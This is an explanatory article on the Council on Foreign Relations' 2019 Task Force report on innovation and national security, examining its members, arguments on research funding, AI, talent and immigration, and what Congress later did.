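# The Council on Foreign Relations Task Force report "Innovation and National Security: Keeping Our Edge" (2019)

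## Who wrote the report and what it argued

In September 2019 a panel of twenty technology executives, investors, university leaders and former officials warned in *Innovation and National Security* (Manyika, McRaven and Segal, 2019) that the United States could lose its technological lead to China. The panel proposed a strategy of more federal money for research, more scientists and engineers, faster adoption of commercial technology by the Pentagon, and closer work with allies. It was an Independent Task Force of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organization and think tank founded in 1921 that publishes the journal *Foreign Affairs*. James Manyika, chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, and William McRaven, a retired four-star admiral who had led US Special Operations Command, chaired the panel.

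### How the Task Force worked

CFR takes no policy positions of its own, but since 1995 it has convened panels that do, according to its *Task Force Program*. Once a panel starts work, it is independent of CFR and solely responsible for what it publishes. The members deliberate in private and then decide whether to join a consensus. Observers take part in the discussions but do not sign; this Task Force had four. A signature commits a member to "the general policy thrust and judgments reached by the group", though not to every finding or recommendation, and any member may add a further or dissenting view. These terms make it fairly easy to agree. The twenty signatures therefore show that the members accepted the direction of the argument, but not which proposals each of them favored.

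Six of the twenty Task Force members signed three additional statements, on the national laboratories, on ties between the military and technologists, and on climate research and China. All six also endorsed the main text. At the launch event (transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Report Launch of CFR Independent Task Force on Innovation and National Security*), an audience member called one of these statements a dissent, and McRaven replied that it was an additional comment. He was right, since the six mostly wanted more of something or a different emphasis.

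Adam Segal ran the project and wrote the text. He directed CFR's program on digital and cyberspace policy and had written books on Chinese technology. Two members, the venture capitalist Nicholas Beim and Regina Dugan, a former head of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, commented on every draft. CFR held roundtables for its members in Boston, New York, Palo Alto, San Francisco and Washington. The Task Force also met experts from the National Intelligence Council and heard briefings from Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, and Michael Kratsios, then the White House's deputy chief technology officer. "Innovation and National Security" criticizes at some length the administration Kratsios worked for.

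By the affiliations they listed in 2019, seven members worked at technology companies, including Doug Beck of Apple, Mira Patel of Facebook and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and then an adviser to its parent company, Alphabet. Five were investors, including Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Jerry Yang, a co-founder of Yahoo. Four came from universities and research institutes, including L. Rafael Reif, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Manyika, Dugan and Nicole Lamb-Hale of the investigations firm Kroll were consultants, broadly defined, and Segal worked at CFR. Many members had also served in government. Raj Shah had run the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology from companies new to defense work, and Laura Tyson had chaired Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers.

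The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) called the panel bipartisan in its press release, *Absent a New National Strategy, the U.S. Risks Losing Its Edge* (2019). The members' biographies only weakly support that description. McRaven had advised both George W. Bush and Barack Obama, but all the civilian posts that the biographies link to a named president were under Clinton or Obama.

### The argument

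Manyika and colleagues begin their argument by describing a pipeline from science to industry, in which the federal government pays for research, universities carry it out and train people in the process, and companies turn the results into products. Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research office, helped to formalize this system, and in 1945 he argued in *Science: The Endless Frontier* for continuing to fund science in peacetime. Crises sped up the process. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Congress established NASA and the agency that became DARPA, and federal spending on research and development nearly doubled in four years. The Task Force traces touch screens and GPS to Defense Department research, and cites a 2019 study in which nearly a third of recent patented US inventions relied on federally funded science.

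According to "Innovation and National Security," companies cannot simply take over basic research, which is done to gain knowledge with no particular product in view. Companies invest where they expect to capture the return, and the returns from basic research tend to come late and often go to someone else. Companies will therefore underfund it even where the country as a whole would gain. The case for federal funding, as opposed to research funding in general, depends on this argument.

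The Task Force then named three pressures on the system. One was the speed of change. The telephone took fifty years from its invention to reach half of American homes, while the smartphone reached half of Americans in five. This comparison overstates the acceleration a little, since telephone companies had to string a wire to each house and smartphone makers could use existing networks. Average tenure on the S&P 500 index of large companies had fallen from sixty-one years in 1958 to seventeen in 2011.

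Another pressure was that private firms with global supply chains now developed much of the technology that armies needed. From the 1950s to the 1970s, the Pentagon had paid for almost half of US semiconductor research. By 2015, the four largest American defense contractors together spent only 27 percent as much on research and development as Google did. The Pentagon had lost much of its power to steer the industry, and rival governments could buy many of the same products. In commercial drones, the American company 3D Robotics had relied on contract manufacturers and lost its market to DJI of Shenzhen, which designed and built its own drones. By 2019, DJI held 70 percent of sales. The Task Force concluded that military advantage would go to whichever country integrated commercial technology fastest.

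The remaining pressure was China, which was both an economic partner and a strategic competitor. It posed a different problem from the Soviet Union because American and Chinese laboratories, companies and universities had become closely connected, and both countries had profited from the exchange.

The report proposed a strategy with four parts. Washington should restore federal research funding to its historical average as a share of the economy. It should educate more scientists and engineers at home and make it easier for foreign graduates to stay. The Pentagon and other agencies should set aside money to adopt commercial technology quickly and bring technologists into government. And the United States should form a technology alliance of ten to fifteen countries that would agree on common rules and controls for emerging technologies. The members wanted action within five years, a deadline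 that passed in September 2024, to secure American predominance for two decades.

One sentence sums up the attitude behind all four: "Slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it." Manyika and colleagues called export controls and limits on Chinese investment necessary but secondary, and asked officials to draw them narrowly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal said at the launch that the United States could not outspend China or graduate as many engineers, and that its strength had always been its place at the center of a network that included Europe and Japan.

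### China and the Trump administration, as of 2019

The Task Force found evidence of both strength and weakness in China. Among the strengths, Chinese spending on research and development had grown thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015. In 2017 it was $254 billion, about 45 percent of the American figure at market exchange rates and 88 percent when adjusted for purchasing power. Manyika and colleagues expected it to match or pass American spending after 2030. Chinese universities awarded 1.65 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2014, up from 359,000 in 2000. China had overtaken the United States in scientific papers published in 2016, and one study found that it published more high-impact papers in twenty-three of thirty fields with clear technological uses. Beijing also had industrial plans for semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and artificial intelligence, and a policy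 of "civil-military fusion" meant to move civilian technology into weapons.

China also had weaknesses. It spent about 5 percent of its research money on basic research, compared with 17 percent in the United States, and its companies depended on American semiconductors. State direction led to waste and corruption, and grants often went to scientists with the right connections. The Communist Party was also tightening its control over technology firms it had previously left fairly free. In 2017–18, American companies spent more than five times as much on research as their Chinese competitors.

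The 2019 report's view of China as a fast follower with one serious dependency is now dated. In *U.S. Economic Security*, a later CFR panel (Muzinich, Raimondo and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the Chinese government had spent $900 billion on artificial intelligence, quantum technology and biotechnology over the previous decade, and reported that China was outspending the United States two to one on quantum technology. In his foreword, CFR's president, Michael Froman, judged China well on its way to competing in such technologies, if not leading them, and gave export controls, investment restrictions and industrial policy an "essential role" in keeping the American edge. Controls had been secondary in the 2019 report. Only Tyson sat on both panels, so the difference reflects a large shift in establishment opinion rather than one group changing its mind.

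The Task Force gave the first Trump administration a mixed review that leaned negative. The members credited the White House with drawing attention to AI and 5G mobile networks, raising the budgets of DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, and confronting China over the theft of intellectual property. They criticized its repeated attempts to cut civilian science budgets, its visa restrictions and its tariffs on allies. Its executive order on AI came without new money. They called the overall effort too incremental and narrow, and accused the administration of "over-weaponizing" trade policy.

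### Premises and interests

The argument depends on a few premises, the safest of which is that markets underfund basic research. This follows from ordinary economics and fits the history, though that history is a list of successes. GPS and the internet show that federal research can bring enormous benefits, but they are weak evidence of what the next billion dollars would buy. Manyika and colleagues also concede that the pipeline was always a simplification, with feedback between its stages.

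The results of basic research are public, and the Task Force wanted them to stay that way, so a discovery made with federal money at MIT is available in Shenzhen within days. The members also argued that advantage goes to whoever integrates technology fastest. If so, more funding for basic research gives the United States an advantage only if American companies, agencies and workers are quicker to use the results. The funding proposals therefore depend on the success of the proposals on talent and Pentagon adoption, which are usually harder to carry out than a budget increase because they require the government to change its habits.

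The Task Force preferred outpacing China to slowing it down because it predicted that China, if cut off from American technology, would build its own, and that American firms would lose sales in the meantime. That is plausible, and the Task Force could point to Beijing's drive for self-reliance after Washington acted against the telecommunications company Huawei. But the Task Force also listed dependence on American chips among China's weaknesses, and that dependence is the best argument for export controls. In 2019 there was little evidence either way on whether denying China technology would delay it long enough to be useful.

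Twelve of the twenty Task Force members worked for technology companies or investment firms, and several of the proposals would have sent money or skilled workers to businesses like theirs. The Task Force wanted agencies to set aside part of their budgets to support young defense-technology companies. Beim had invested in Percipient.ai, which sold computer vision for national security, and Amir Husain ran the AI company SparkCognition. The heads of MIT and the Broad Institute, a genomics research center, endorsed a large new investment in universities. The Task Force also asked the Pentagon to keep the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee that Schmidt had chaired. Some members had business ties to China that gave them a reason to favor restraint toward it. Yang was a director of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, and Jim Breyer was co-chairman of IDG Capital, an investment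 firm based in Beijing. No member listed a traditional weapons manufacturer as an employer.

The report discloses most of these ties in the biographies at the back. They do not show that anyone argued in bad faith, and most people who know how start-ups deal with the Pentagon have worked in or invested in start-ups. But the ties are a reason to look hardest at the proposals on which members had both expertise and a stake. Critics have raised the same concern about similar panels. For example, Responsible Statecraft's *Booming tech sector wants govt intervention for 'national security'* attacks the 2025 CFR panel, one of whose chairs ran the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, as a group that stood to gain from the subsidies it recommended.

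Schmidt drew similar criticism for his work on a government commission. Senator Warren complained that his investments, and the lack of public disclosure about them, created an appearance of influence-peddling (Senator Warren's office, 2022). His spokesperson told CNBC that Schmidt had followed all the rules (quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*). CNBC saw no indication that he had broken any and noted that the commission was by design a group of industry participants (article reposted by Newsio).

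### The NSCAI and the tests of influence

That commission covered much of the same ground as the Task Force but had official standing, which matters to any claim about what the Task Force achieved. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) identified Representative Elise Stefanik as the key lawmaker behind the provision. The fifteen members, announced in January 2019 according to C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019), included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Schmidt was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was the vice chair. The original schedule, which the privacy group EPIC (2020) published, called for a final report in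 October 2020, but the commissioners delivered it in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Congress and the president that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commission also drafted legislation, some of which Congress passed, a route into law that the Task Force did not have.

Suppose, then, that Congress or the Pentagon later did something the Task Force had recommended. Four kinds of evidence could connect the two.

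- **Citation.** A committee report or a commission footnote that names the Task Force is the plainest sign. A missing citation proves little. In an NSCAI memo that EPIC (2021) obtained, the commission named seventeen organizations its staff had recently consulted; CFR is not among them, but the list ends with "and many others".
- **Shared people.** Schmidt sat on both bodies. Representative Jim Himes attended the launch, and Beim and Himes wrote an article together on its theme that month. Such ties establish that ideas could travel, and leave the direction open.
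- **Matching text.** The more peculiar the match, the better. Calls for more research money are everywhere. A "Digital Service Academy", which both the Task Force and the NSCAI proposed under nearly the same name, is a more telling coincidence.
- **Timing.** This test is best at ruling things out. The Task Force cannot have inspired the NSCAI, which Congress created thirteen months before the report appeared. NSCAI commissioners held an orientation seminar on March 11, 2019, as a press release in EPIC (2020) records, so they had also begun work six months before they could have read the finished text.

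Even a proposal that passes all four tests may owe nothing to the Task Force, because both may have drawn on older work. At the launch, McRaven said he did not think any of the ideas were "fundamentally new". Abby Joseph Cohen of Goldman Sachs then recalled, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, that she and Manyika had served on an earlier panel hosted by the White House. That panel made more than twenty suggestions on the same subject, and she said Congress took up almost none of them. Segal's endnotes also include an earlier source. The Task Force wanted a new version of the National Defense Education Act, the 1958 law that paid for science and language education after Sputnik. For the history of that period, Segal cites, among other sources, a January 2006 paper from the Association of American Universities called "National Defense Education and Innovation Initiative".

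## The proposal to restore federal research funding

The Task Force's most expensive request was for the White House and Congress to raise federal spending on research and development from 0.7 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) to 1.1 percent, which the Task Force called the historical average. In 2018 dollars, annual spending would rise from $146 billion to about $230 billion. The Task Force also asked federal and state governments to invest up to $20 billion more a year in universities for five years, and the White House to announce "moonshots", ambitious projects with a high risk of failure and no expectation of quick profit.

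The university money would fund research across disciplines, in fields such as AI, quantum computing and clean energy, as well as scholarships, test facilities and start-ups. Agencies, universities and companies would choose the moonshot problems together. Suggestions included threat-detection networks, commercial quantum computers and carbon-capture technology. Companies would share the early research and compete later on products. Where companies saw little commercial interest, the government would pay for the research and arrange early purchases. One precedent was Sematech, a consortium that the American semiconductor industry founded in 1987, after the US share of the market for a common type of memory chip fell from 70 to 20 percent in eight years. DARPA gave it $500 million over five years. The Task Force did not estimate the cost of its own moonshots.

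### What the target would cost

Raising federal research funding to 1.1 percent of GDP would have taken another $84 billion a year, an increase of 58 percent. The university plan would have cost $100 billion over five years. With both in full effect, new spending would have reached $104 billion a year, of which the states would have paid an unspecified share.

Segal gave some different numbers at the launch event. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he put the historical level at "about 1.6 percent" and described the university plan as a five-year, $20 billion initiative. Funding at 1.6 percent of GDP would have cost about $330 billion a year. He probably misspoke, because *Keeping Our Edge*, his summary for the Council's website, repeats the report's figures.

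The Task Force did not specify which years its "historical average" for federal research funding covers, though it named 1987 to 2002 when it asked states to restore their funding per university student. Federal research funding peaked at 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964, during the race to the Moon, and fell to 1.2 percent in 1985 and 0.66 percent in 2016, so the average depends heavily on the starting year. The case for public research also does not show that 1.1 percent is the right amount and 0.9 percent too little, so the target is better understood as a statement of ambition.

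Federal funding has since come no closer to the proposed level. It was 0.63 percent of GDP in 2024, or $148 billion in 2017 dollars, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a federal agency. The right-hand column below is based on that amount converted to 2024 dollars and on GDP calculated from the percentage.

| | 2018 (Task Force) | 2024 (estimate) |
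|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | $146 billion | about $186 billion |
| Share of GDP | 0.7 percent | 0.63 percent |
| Funding at 1.1 percent of GDP | about $230 billion | about $325 billion |
| Gap | about $84 billion | about $139 billion |
| Increase needed | 58 percent | 75 percent |

Federal research funding rose by 16 percent after inflation between 2018 and 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. That is roughly a quarter of the increase the Task Force wanted. The economy grew at about the same pace, so funding hardly changed as a share of GDP. The apparent fall from 0.7 percent in the table comes mainly from a difference in sources. The center's own figure for 2018 is lower than the Task Force's and also works out at about 0.63 percent of GDP. The 2024 figures are estimates. In 2025, the US government's research budget fell by 7.9 percent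 after inflation, according to the OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries that compiles research statistics.

### Whether companies could fill the gap

Companies, meanwhile, increased their research spending from 1.81 percent of GDP in 2014 to 2.54 percent in 2024, which raises the question of why the government should spend more too.

The Task Force argued that companies underfund research whose benefits go mostly to others. It added that Bell Labs and IBM Research had once turned basic science into products, but shareholders now pushed companies toward small improvements in existing technology. McRaven argued at the launch that private investors look for results they can sell soon, whereas GPS and the internet needed many years of funding first. The Task Force also held that public research encourages companies to spend more of their own money.

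Spending since 2018 provides a rough test of the Task Force's argument. Total American research and development spending grew by $390 billion between 2018 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation, and businesses supplied most of the growth. About 72 percent of the increase went to development, the late stage in which companies turn knowledge into products, and only 12 percent went to basic research. Spending on basic research rose from $98 billion to $145 billion, but its share of the total fell from 16.2 percent to 14.6 percent. This shift is consistent with the Task Force's argument, although some companies changed how they reported their spending in 2023, which makes the years harder to compare.

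The evidence on how much public research pays back is weaker. Manyika and colleagues cited an estimate that $3.8 billion of federal spending on genomics between 1988 and 2010 had an economic impact of $796 billion, more than $200 for every dollar. Such a figure includes activity that might have happened without federal funding, perhaps later. Genomics is also a famous success, like GPS and the internet, and is not typical of the research that federal grants support.

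*Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5* objects that much of the benefit of public research may go abroad, even if the returns are high. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a Washington think tank that also wants more federal research money but thinks money alone will not keep the United States from losing to China. ITIF cites research finding that most of the benefits of a country's basic research go to other countries. Chinese researchers have access to more than 300 million international articles, ITIF says, while China restricts foreign access to its own. ITIF would shift money toward engineering and applied work for industries that matter to national power. South Korea directs 29 percent of its government research money to industrial technology, compared with 1 percent in the United States.

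This objection weakens the claim that public research grants will keep the United States ahead of China, which was the Task Force's reason for urgency. A grant can still be worth its cost to Americans even if foreigners gain more from it in total. The university plan partly addressed the problem by including specific plans to bring discoveries to market, but the main request was for agency heads to restore basic research in particular.

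ITIF's remedy has its own difficulty, because officials must pick the right technologies. Segal said at the launch that the Task Force had struggled to list the important technologies because they might be different in five years.

Five members wanted some of the money to go to the seventeen National Laboratories that the Department of Energy oversees. DJ Patil, a former US chief data scientist, wrote an additional statement about the laboratories, which Alana Ackerson, Steven Denning, Laura Tyson and Jerry Yang joined. Patil pointed out that the laboratories had discovered twenty-two chemical elements, ran thirty-two of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and had provided computing for the Human Genome Project. They received about $12 billion a year and produced nearly 1,500 inventions and 700 patents. They also gave graduate students access to equipment, such as particle accelerators,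 that few universities could afford.

The Trump administration had proposed cutting the laboratories' funding by 30 percent, and Patil warned in his statement that the cuts would do irreversible damage. He wanted a larger budget for the laboratories, without naming an amount, and wanted the Department of Energy to recruit leaders who would try new ways of organizing research. The main text proposed up to $100 billion for universities but made no separate proposal for the laboratories.

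### The proposals on artificial intelligence

The Task Force wanted part of the new money to go to AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would request the money and then work with Congress and industry on clear measures of success. The proposal did not include a figure for AI spending, although the Task Force had criticized President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI for setting no spending goals, which left no way to judge whether an agency was doing enough.

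The other AI proposals were more specific:

- **Hardware.** DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's standards institute would fund basic research on chips for AI, a field in which the United States already led.
- **Data.** Agencies would publish more of their data in forms that computers can read, and would help build shared collections for training and testing AI in areas such as health care, farming and transportation. A "National Discovery Database" would cover problems of national security.
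- **Sector plans.** The Commerce Department could run a network of institutes for AI in manufacturing, for example, and the National Institutes of Health could work with universities and companies on diagnosis and treatment.
- **Privacy.** Congress would pass a federal law that set duties for organizations handling data but let them choose the technology for meeting those duties.

The data proposals rested on a belief that China's centralized access to data gave it an advantage. A law that Trump signed in January 2019 already required agencies to publish nonsensitive data in machine-readable form, but Congress had provided no money for the work. The belief about China's advantage holds better for some kinds of AI than others. Large language models, which came to dominate the field a few years later, learn mainly from text that companies gather from the internet, and American companies could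 gather it as well as Chinese ones. Government data is more useful for specialized systems, such as those that read medical scans.

The report's main text mentions AI safety once, in describing a Pentagon strategy that aimed, among other things, to lead in military AI ethics and safety. The Task Force proposed no research on making AI systems reliable or keeping them under human control. It discussed privacy and lost jobs, and it wanted allies to agree on norms for governing AI, but it was most concerned that another country would get ahead.

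The NSCAI specified a funding amount, which the Task Force had not done. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) lists the commission's requests by agency, including $2 billion for non-military AI research in fiscal 2022 and another $60 billion in later years. Those sums match a plan to double the amount every year until it reaches $32 billion in fiscal 2026, which would be about a sixth of all federal research spending in 2024. Federal Budget IQ, which analyzes the budget for subscribers, advised them to treat the requests as "aspirational" because spending limits left Congress little room to approve them.

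### What Congress authorized and what it paid for

In May 2020, eight months after the Task Force reported, Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young introduced the Endless Frontier Act, named after Vannevar Bush's report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. They proposed $100 billion over five years for research on critical technologies, mostly through a new branch of the NSF. The Task Force's university plan had the same amount, period and focus.

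The Task Force also had ties to MIT, which stood to gain from such a bill. MIT's president, Rafael Reif, was a member, and Segal thanked David Goldston of MIT for his close readings of the drafts. But $100 billion is a round number that the senators could have chosen independently, so these ties do not show where they got it.

Congress folded a version of the bill into the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The law provided about $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research, but for science it mostly authorized spending, setting ceilings and leaving later Congresses to provide the money. It authorized about $81 billion for the NSF over five years. The ceiling for fiscal 2024 was $15.6 billion, and Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

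The new technology branch did especially badly, receiving 8.9 percent of the NSF's money in fiscal 2023 and 6.8 percent in fiscal 2024, according to ITIF. The 2024 share was roughly $620 million, about 3 percent of the $20 billion a year in the original bill. ITIF blames universities, which lobbied for most of the money to go to grants for projects that scientists choose themselves. Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, puts more of the blame on Congress in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026). He objects to laws that gave the NSF new obligations "and never sent the money". Both explanations can be true, since Congress sent much less than it had authorized and the agency's older programs kept most of what arrived.

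Two people connected with the Task Force later ran the White House science office. Eric Lander, a Task Force member who headed the Broad Institute, became its director under President Biden in 2021 and resigned in February 2022, six months before the CHIPS and Science Act became law. Michael Kratsios, who had briefed the Task Force, took over the office in 2025, in Trump's second term. A sympathetic director may help a proposal, but the president's budget office and Congress decide how much to spend.

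For fiscal 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half, from about $9 billion to about $4 billion. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to science, as Hourihan observes in *It's Official*, and gave the agency a little under $9 billion.

The budget for fiscal 2027 was still unsettled in early December 2026, and agencies were running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that Senate appropriators, unlike the House, had proposed modest increases for the NSF and NASA's science programs. The House version of the stopgap law also paused a plan to give political appointees control over science grants, according to Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*.

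Congress has thus protected science from the deepest cuts without moving toward 1.1 percent. The Task Force considered predictable funding as important as a higher total, and wanted the federal government to shield research from both political and budgetary swings. A laboratory that hears each spring that it could lose half its grants has trouble hiring for a five-year project, even if the threat usually recedes by winter and the money eventually comes.

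### China's spending

The Task Force forecast that China would match or pass American research spending after 2030. By at least one common measure, this happened sooner. The OECD estimates that China moved ahead in 2024. Hourihan, of the Association of American Universities, puts total spending from all sources at $1.03 trillion for China and $1.01 trillion for the United States.

The result depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. The OECD adjusts for purchasing power, because a yuan buys more in China than it would at the market exchange rate. Its latest estimate is that 3.5 yuan buy as much as a dollar, which puts Chinese spending at 102 percent of the American total. At 4 yuan to the dollar, the estimate for 2020, Chinese spending was between 90 and 95 percent. At market exchange rates it was about half. The OECD warns that its conversions reflect prices across the whole economy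 rather than the prices of laboratories and engineers. The safest conclusion is that the two countries now do similar amounts of research, several years earlier than the Task Force expected.

China also devoted more of its economy to research than the Task Force had foreseen. At the report's launch in 2019, Manyika expected China's research spending to reach about 2.5 percent of GDP within a decade. By 2024, it had reached 2.7 percent.

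Meeting the 1.1 percent target in 2024 would have added about $139 billion to American research spending, enough to put it roughly a tenth above China's on the OECD's main measure. The Task Force also counted on allies' work. OECD members, which include the United States and most of its allies, accounted for about $2.3 trillion of the $3.8 trillion spent on research worldwide in 2024.

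## The proposals on students, immigrants and technologists in government

Much of any increase in research funding pays for researchers, and the Task Force thought the country would run short of them. American universities produced 740,000 science and engineering graduates in 2014, fewer than half as many as Chinese universities. The Task Force conceded that a substantial share of Chinese programs were of lower quality, but considered the number of graduates a strength. It also worried about the supply of researchers from abroad. On one estimate, foreign students would soon earn half of all American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), but the number of new foreign students had fallen by 3.3 percent in 2016–17 and by another 6.6 percent the year after.

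### Scholarships and student debt

The Task Force wanted the White House, Congress and universities to develop a new National Defense Education Act. It would pay for up to 25,000 competitive undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 graduate fellowships in STEM. Federal science agencies would also expand their existing fellowships, including a Pentagon program that pays for degrees in return for national service.

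Besides fellowships and student loans, the 1958 act also supported new science and mathematics courses for schools and trained the teachers. The 2019 version started at university, which is too late for students who have already fallen behind in mathematics.

The Task Force modeled its student debt proposal on the Cybersecurity Talent Initiative, which Mastercard, Microsoft, the software company Workday and a nonprofit had launched in April 2019. Graduates spend two years at a federal agency, after which they can move to a private employer and receive up to $75,000 toward their loans. The Task Force wanted similar programs for AI and quantum computing. Such programs give companies recruits with two years of government experience, but they are less useful to an agency that needs people to stay.

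The Task Force also wanted to bring more women and minorities into science. Women made up 47 percent of the workforce but 28 percent of its scientists and engineers, and they left technology jobs at a rate 45 percent higher than men's. The Task Force reported that 2.7 percent of African Americans and 2.2 percent of Latinos held a STEM degree, but gave no comparable figure for white Americans. Its proposals included mentoring, childcare on campus, help with living costs and a pause of up to a year in the tenure clock for new parents. One model was the Meyerhoff Scholars Program at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a leading source of African Americans with science and engineering doctorates.

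Congress has not passed a new NDEA. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Re-Engineering American Security* (2023) was still urging national security officials to take up education as a cause. It suggested adding education measures to the defense authorization act, because Congress passes it every year. Some support for students has since weakened. In 2025 the NSF at first offered 1,000 new graduate research fellowships, about half as many as the year before, and later added 500. It also canceled many grants meant to widen participation in science, saying they no longer fit its priorities.

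### Where the scholarship numbers came from

The Task Force's figures of 25,000 and 5,000 had appeared fourteen years earlier in *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* (2005), a report by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. AIP's *Recommendations from New National Academies Report* (2005) reproduces the proposals, including "25,000 new 4-year competitive undergraduate scholarships each year" and 5,000 new graduate fellowships a year. Both awards were for US citizens and worth up to $20,000 annually.

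The Task Force kept the numbers and the word "competitive" from the 2005 plan but dropped "each year". Under that plan, 100,000 undergraduates would have held scholarships at any one time, at a cost of up to $2 billion a year. If the Task Force meant 25,000 scholarships in total, its program would have been a quarter as large. At $20,000 each, its 30,000 awards would then have cost $600 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $84 billion it wanted to add to research.

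The Task Force cited no source for the two numbers. They match those in the 2005 report too closely to be chance, so Segal or someone who advised him probably took them from that report or from a later document that repeated them.

The NSCAI proposed its own second NDEA in its March 2021 final report, calling for 25,000 undergraduate, 5,000 graduate and 500 PhD-level scholarships. These numbers match both the Task Force report and the 2005 report, so the commission could equally have taken them from either.

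If anything, the rest of the commission's plan suggests that it drew on the older sources. In an article for The Hill, NSCAI commissioners listed the scholarships along with teacher training, after-school and summer programs, and changes to student testing. The Task Force's version had none of these additions. The 1958 act and the 2005 report both included teacher training, and the National Academies wanted to recruit 10,000 new science and mathematics teachers a year.

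The name was not new either, since the National Academies' *Science and Technology Issues in National and Homeland Security* had already proposed a new NDEA "for the 21st century", with graduate fellowships and loan forgiveness for undergraduates. In 2001 another federal commission had recommended a similar law, according to AIP, with scholarships and loan forgiveness for scientists who entered government or military service. In 2006 The Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution, argued for more graduate fellowships and described the basic message of the many reports on scientific talent as "uniform". Because the Task Force was repeating a standard Washington proposal, its influence on later versions is very hard to detect.

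### Green cards and visas

The immigration proposals were bolder. Under them, Congress would "staple a green card to an advanced diploma", giving permanent residence to any foreigner who earned a STEM master's degree or doctorate at an American university. In 2005 the National Academies had more cautiously recommended a one-year visa extension for new doctoral graduates, and faster residence for those who found a job and passed a security check.

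The Task Force also supported two existing bills. By its account, the Startup Act would let 75,000 immigrants a year stay temporarily if they had raised enough money to start a company, and permanently if the company succeeded. The DREAM Act would offer citizenship to undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children and who studied or served in the military. The Task Force also wanted the administration to remove new obstacles to the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. The government refused 4 percent of applications to extend these visas in 2016 and 18 percent in early 2019.

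The case for these measures depends partly on a shortage of workers, but the evidence for a general shortage is weak. The Task Force cited a projection that American universities would produce fewer than 30 percent of the graduates needed for 1.4 million computing jobs. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Technical Talent in Government* compares more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020 with 71,000 new graduates a year. Both comparisons assume that only people with computing degrees can take computing jobs, but many programmers studied something else. The Task Force observed that fears of a shortage had returned almost every decade since Sputnik. It named shortfalls only in particular fields, such as cybersecurity and aerospace engineering, whereas a green card for every STEM master's graduate would cover many more fields.

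Another objection is that a larger supply of engineers can hold down their pay, which benefits employers, including the companies where several Task Force members worked. Universities could also sell short master's programs as a route to residence. Most of the people the Task Force wanted to keep were also already staying. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019) puts the share of foreign computer science PhDs who remained in the United States after graduating at around 80 percent.

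Supporters can reply that the number of jobs is not fixed, because immigrants also start companies. The Task Force reported that immigrants were about twice as likely to start a company as people born in America, and that immigrants or their children had founded 60 percent of the most valuable technology companies. These figures are better evidence for immigration in general than for this proposal. Of the three founders the Task Force named, Sergey Brin of Google and Pierre Omidyar of eBay arrived as children, and Andy Grove of Intel arrived as a refugee.

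A stronger reply is that a green card lets graduates do more once they stay. An H-1B worker depends on an employer to sponsor the visa, while a green card holder can change jobs freely, found a company and eventually become a citizen. Most jobs that require a security clearance are open only to citizens. The argument is most convincing for people with doctorates, who have trained for years and are relatively few, and the NSCAI later limited its own version of the proposal to them. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* says the commission also proposed visas for entrepreneurs and twice as many employment-based green cards.

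Congress came closest to acting in February 2022, when the House passed a bill that would have exempted foreigners with STEM doctorates, and some with master's degrees, from the annual limits on green cards. The bill would also have created a visa for start-up founders. The Senate's bill had neither provision, and negotiators left both out of the CHIPS and Science Act that August. The House passed a version of the DREAM Act in 2021, but the Senate did not. The Startup Act has not become law.

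In June 2024 Donald Trump, then a candidate, said that foreign graduates of American colleges should receive green cards automatically. But in September 2025, as president, he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, initially for a year. Officials explained the next month that the fee did not apply to people already in the country who were switching from another visa, such as a student visa. This exemption covered many of the graduates the Task Force had in mind, but not engineers whom companies wanted to hire directly from abroad.

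Foreign enrollment fell sharply during the pandemic but then recovered, reaching a record of nearly 1.2 million in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education. But the institute's fall 2025 survey found 17 percent fewer new foreign students than a year earlier, a much larger drop than those that had alarmed the Task Force.

### Chinese students and research security

The Task Force accepted that China was taking scientific knowledge from American universities but opposed a broad ban on Chinese students. It argued that a ban would deprive laboratories of talented people and help the Communist Party present itself as the protector of Chinese people everywhere. It proposed that universities control access to sensitive technologies more tightly and enforce their rules on disclosing foreign money, and that the FBI receive more resources to examine students case by case. Basic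 research would stay open, as President Reagan had directed in 1985.

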